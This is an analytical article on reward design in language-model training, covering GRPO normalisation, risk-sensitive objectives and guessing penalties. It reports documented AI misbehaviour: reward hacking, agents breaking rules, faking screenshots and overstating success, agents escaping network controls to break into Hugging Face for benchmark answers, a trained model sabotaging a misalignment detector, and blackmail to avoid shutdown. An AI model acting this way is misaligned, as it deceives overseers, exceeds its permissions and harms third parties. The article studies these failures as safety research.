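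Graded rewards can have a different effect because GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation. Suppose nine attempts score 5 and the tenth takes a shortcut that scores 6 nine times in ten and −100 otherwise. The shortcut averages −4.6, far below 5. But its advantage is +3 when it works and −3 when it fails, or +2.4 on average, so training reinforces it. By the same calculation, training would still favour the shortcut when half the group takes it.

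A larger penalty doesn't correct this, since a lone failure gets an advantage of −3 whether the penalty is 100 or a million. GRPO can therefore give too little weight to rare disasters, as it did to the rare large win in the earlier example. Some variants leave out the division, including the one in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. Without the division, the shortcut's average advantage is −8.6, so training discourages it.

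### A risk-seeking objective

That paper's main change is to replace the average reward with the exponential-utility objective introduced earlier, in which a larger $\beta$ means a greater appetite for risk. Suppose one answer always earns 0.6, and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The safe answer counts as 0.6 at every $\beta$. The gamble counts as about 0.5, its average, when $\beta$ is close to 0. It counts as more than the safe answer once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.82, and at $\beta=8$ it counts as 0.91, close to its maximum of 1.

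With a right-or-wrong reward, the objective for a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$ becomes

$$J=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+p\,(e^{\beta}-1)\right)$$

This always rises with $p$, so the best policy for any single prompt is still the one most likely to be right. The objective only changes how much each prompt matters, so "risk-seeking" here mostly means giving more weight to hard problems. An extra percentage point of success raises the objective $e^\beta$ times as much on a prompt the model never solves as on one it always solves, or about 7.4 times as much at $\beta=2$.

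In a simple test with 100 actions, the policy started near an action worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. Ordinary training settled for 0.6, and training with $\beta$ of at least 4 found the best action. The paper also proves that beyond some point a larger $\beta$ slows learning. On language models, $\beta=2$ gave a good balance. These are averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1: untrained, GRPO, risk-seeking | Pass@32: untrained, GRPO, risk-seeking |
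|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7, 21.4, 21.3 | 30.5, 37.5, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9, 26.6, 28.6 | 28.7, 45.3, 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8, 27.7, 30.3 | 38.4, 48.1, 53.1 |

The risk-seeking version improved pass@32 in all three cases without losing much pass@1, and it gave a wider range of answers than GRPO. But for two other models it still fell behind the base model at large $k$. Giving more weight to a rare right answer can't help when no attempt in the group is right.

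### A risk-averse objective that also helps

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, report gains from an objective they call risk-averse. They group questions into bundles, usually of five, and score each bundle by its number of correct answers. Training gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose the low-score cutoff is 1, the high-score cutoff is 4, and the extra weight on low scores is 1. Under the paper's formula, a bundle with no right answers gets an advantage of −5. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 get −3, −2 and −1, and scores of 4 and 5 get 0. Every answer in a bundle shares its advantage, so training discourages a right answer in a poor bundle along with the wrong ones. But the model also gets a training signal from questions on which all its attempts fail.

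With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for the best competing method. Its lead over the best competitor was largest on AIME24, at 6.7 points, but that is only about two of the test's 30 problems.

The two papers use "risk" to mean different things. In the risk-seeking objective, it means the spread of rewards among attempts at one prompt, where the high end is a rare success on a hard problem. Ren and colleagues use it to mean the spread of scores among bundles of questions, where the low end contains the hard problems. Both objectives therefore shift training toward hard problems, despite their opposite names.

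Ren and colleagues found that a risk-seeking version of their method worked worse than the risk-averse version. It raised accuracy on one maths benchmark from 52% to 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version, and made the model's choices much less varied. But the risk-seeking version favoured the highest-scoring bundles, and so the easier questions. The exponential-utility objective does the opposite, so this result isn't evidence against it. Neither paper tested whether its method makes an agent more or less willing to risk doing harm.

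### When guessing pays

Guessing is the clearest case of a terminal reward leading a model to take risks. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average (0.01) than admitting ignorance. As with the other rewards that have a floor, the model loses no reward by guessing wrong, even if the wrong answer could harm the user.

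Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ (a penalty here, not a number of attempts). With confidence $p$, answering earns $p-k(1-p)$ on average, so it beats "I don't know" only when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1/3 for a wrong answer, a blind guess among four options scores zero on average. Designers can also give credit $a$ for "I don't know", which raises the confidence threshold for answering to $(a+k)/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the penalty. The same calculation applies to a coding agent that can either submit a doubtful repair or report that it hasn't found a working one.

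*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on exams. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess. The paper suggests stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether to answer. The argument is mainly about tests, but the same arithmetic applies to training rewards, which act on the model directly.

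With GRPO, a penalty of $k$ for wrong answers matters only if at least one attempt in the group is "I don't know". If every attempt gives an answer, the advantages are the same for any $k$, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between scoring a wrong answer 0 and scoring it $-k$. In a group of ten with one right answer, eight wrong ones and one "I don't know", the "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.33 without a penalty, the same as a wrong answer, and +1.09 with a penalty of 1. A model that never responds "I don't know" may therefore need examples of that response before a penalty can work.

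A penalty can also be too high at the start of training. A model that is right 20% of the time loses 0.6 per answer on average when $k=1$. It may learn to decline every question and then stop improving, like the driving agent that learned to stay parked.

Training experiments support the basic argument. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which a model declined to answer by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems a tenth of the training data restored much of the model's tendency to decline. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

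Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the size of the penalty while training models on logic puzzles. Models trained with small penalties answered readily, while those trained with large ones often declined. They also found that leading models almost never declined to answer on three standard benchmarks, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties. Stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, may therefore achieve little unless training has taught the model to respond to it.

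### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it did not answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026).

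| Model | Developer | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined, not among all its answers. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, gets 12% wrong and declines 8% has a rate of 60%. One that answers 40% correctly, gets 6% wrong and declines 54% has a rate of 10%. The first model has the higher rate and gives twice as many wrong answers, but also twice as many right ones.

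The figures also don't show how the developers rewarded their models. A low rate could come from a penalty for errors, training on examples of declining to answer, or better-calibrated confidence. A high rate doesn't prove that wrong answers went unpenalized in training, because a model with high confidence in a wrong answer will give it even when the penalty is large. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with different penalties and compare how often they guess at each level of confidence.

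## Observation: what frontier models do when results are what counts

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. METR, an organisation that tests them, reported in June 2025 that some often exploited its scoring instead of doing the task. A researcher who tried to reproduce this notes on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, that OpenAI's o3 did it especially often. In one task that was very easy to exploit, the model had to speed up a training script while keeping the trained model nearly the same.

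METR also tried different instructions. Rogero (2026) reproduces the rates in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*:

| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per instruction. With so few attempts, the differences between the rates could easily be due to chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour.

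Pressure from a prompt lasts for one attempt, but training can give a model a habit that appears under many prompts. Testers can measure the effect of prompts by giving one model different prompts, as METR did. To measure the effect of training, they need models that differ only in their training, which outsiders rarely have.

### How often models cheat

In a later test, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

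| Attempts with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours |
| Neither (left out) | 71 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measure of the model's ability. But a training program that checks only the result and misses the cheating scores attempts by the rule in the last row. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, also acknowledges cases of GPT-5.6 cheating and making up research results, according to the trade publication R&D World.

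METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also covers internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did anything egregious to gain long-term power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes some of METR's findings, including 44 documented incidents. In one, an agent presented a fake screenshot as proof that it had finished. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

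That figure does not show that agents cheat more when tasks are harder. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of attempts, however hard the task, and always succeeds when it does. Cheating then accounts for about 6% of its successes if 90% of its honest attempts succeed, and about 17% if 25% do. The same caution applies to a figure Rogero cites from Cursor, a coding tool company, whose reviewing model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on one benchmark came from finding a known solution.

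Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites a Transluce study that found severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it covered. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld tested three commercial coding agents in *EvilGenie* (2025). They found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI.

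### A target and a set of rules

Some evaluations give an agent a target and rules, then count how often it breaks the rules. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has agents look for a hidden piece of data by breaking into a simulated network, with rules on which systems they may attack. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

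Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business and is scored on the money it has at the end. Ignoring a customer who is owed a $5 refund raises the score by $5, just as $5 of honest profit would. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts to find out how the agent made its money.

An agent that breaks rules in such a simulation may be following an instruction to maximize its balance. Testers could find out how much of the behaviour comes from that instruction by running the same simulation without telling the agent to maximize anything. Any remaining rule-breaking must come from the model's training or the simulation itself.

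### Breaking into a company for the answers

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious known case. In July 2026, agents in an internal test on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A primary cause was that they were looking for the benchmark's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

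The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had set up a shared message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

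The earlier calculations would predict this behavior for an agent that gets no reward for stopping and no penalty for harm along the way. But the agents also misjudged what would raise their score. Most already had the right answer to their task, but carried on because they had read that the benchmark also checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so further break-ins could not improve their scores. The attack went on longer because the agents believed the steps counted and tried to pass the check without doing the work.

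OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. It says this may have contributed to the incident. In a later test, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Some agents that had found the same message board refused to take part.

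OpenAI is now making wider use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This resembles giving credit for "I don't know", and the same threshold rule applies. If a successful cheat earns 1, a credit of 0.3 for stopping on an impossible task makes stopping the better choice only if the grader accepts fewer than 30% of cheats. Giving the same credit on solvable tasks would lead an agent to give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. The grader therefore has to distinguish impossible tasks from solvable ones, but there may be tasks in this benchmark that nobody knows how to classify.

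### What a model learns from successful cheating

Laboratories can test the effect of training directly by teaching a model to cheat. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks used in developing Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply just when it learned to cheat.

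The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also learned to cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' goals. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting misalignment, it produced a deliberately weak one. Further training on human ratings made it behave well in chats, but not in programming.

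Anthropic then changed only the instructions during training. When the instructions allowed cheating, the model showed much less of the other misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made that misbehaviour worse. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to disobey. Researchers call giving this permission inoculation prompting, and Anthropic uses it as a backstop when training Claude. In other work on the technique, Anthropic tests the trained models with ordinary prompts, so the effect is on what the models learned, not just on how they respond to the permission.

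In a larger 2026 experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations based on the recent incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems to get the answers. It never did so before this training. Where there was no clear grader or no rewarded way to misbehave, the trained model behaved well, and the researchers found no self-preservation or sabotage of research.

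This is the best evidence that rewarding successful cheats can produce this kind of overreach. But comparing the model before and after training doesn't separate the effect of the cheating from that of the extra reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a copy trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate them. The experiment also didn't vary the balance between rewards for results and rewards for steps.

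### What the reward mix might explain

A heavier weight on the steps could discourage cheating if the step grader recognises it. Suppose a task is impossible, a cheat passes the final check, and the reward gives weight $w$ to the steps. If the steps of a cheat score 0.2 and those of an honest failure score 0.8, the honest failure earns more when

$$0.8\,w>0.2\,w+(1-w)$$

which means $w$ above 0.625. A small weight on the steps would leave the cheat ahead. If the grader didn't notice the cheating and gave it 0.8 too, no weight below 1 would help.

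Outsiders can't make this calculation for leading closed models because the developers don't publish the reward weights. OpenAI mentions graders that assess how a task is done, but not how much their scores count. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, so that the model has less reason to hide its intentions. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1-Zero's rewards, which gave no weight to the steps.

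We can't tell whether too much weight on the result caused a high rate of cheating unless we know how much weight training gave to the result and to the steps. There are several other possible causes.

Flawed tests can make a model's behaviour suggest worse intentions than it had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

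Vague instructions can also contribute. In 9 of 43 runs in AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in AISI's testing. OpenAI notes that the agents had internet access but no explicit rules for using it, which AISI considers a possible cause.

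More capable models may cheat successfully more often without trying to cheat more often. If a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs and the success rate of those attempts rises from 10% to 80%, successful cheats rise from 1% of runs to 8%. Training would then reinforce cheating more often. The evidence on whether more capable models try to cheat more often is mixed. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Of three other studies that Rogero compares, two found more reward hacking in more capable models, each with an exception for one developer's models, and one found less.

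Models may also imitate what they read. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat, but contained no demonstrations of cheating, could raise or lower the amount of cheating, depending on their content.

Rewards for something other than the result can create strange habits too. Rogero recounts that OpenAI rewarded a "nerdy" personality and found that answers mentioning goblins scored higher. Later models mentioned goblins far too often.

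### Falling rates and their possible causes

Some newer models cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for tasks that are impossible to complete honestly:

| Task and instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, warning against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
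| Using a computer, warning against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of 40 attempts. In a test of that size, the fall from 45% to 37.5% is a difference of only three attempts and could be chance. The drop from 31.6% to 3.8% is much larger and suggests that the newer model follows a warning that the older one ignored. Anthropic also reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6.

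Anthropic decided to improve its safety training after Claude 4, when tests with fictional dilemmas showed models blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic writes that the cause of such failures was unclear at first. Qi and colleagues say that Anthropic also puts significant effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking in its normal training runs. These changes could explain the lower rates, but several happened together, and we can't tell from the rates how much each contributed or whether the weight on results changed.

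A lower rate can also mean that a model hides its cheating better or recognises the test. METR warns that it might become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat looked largely normal in standard alignment tests, even though it attacked other companies' systems in the simulations. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.
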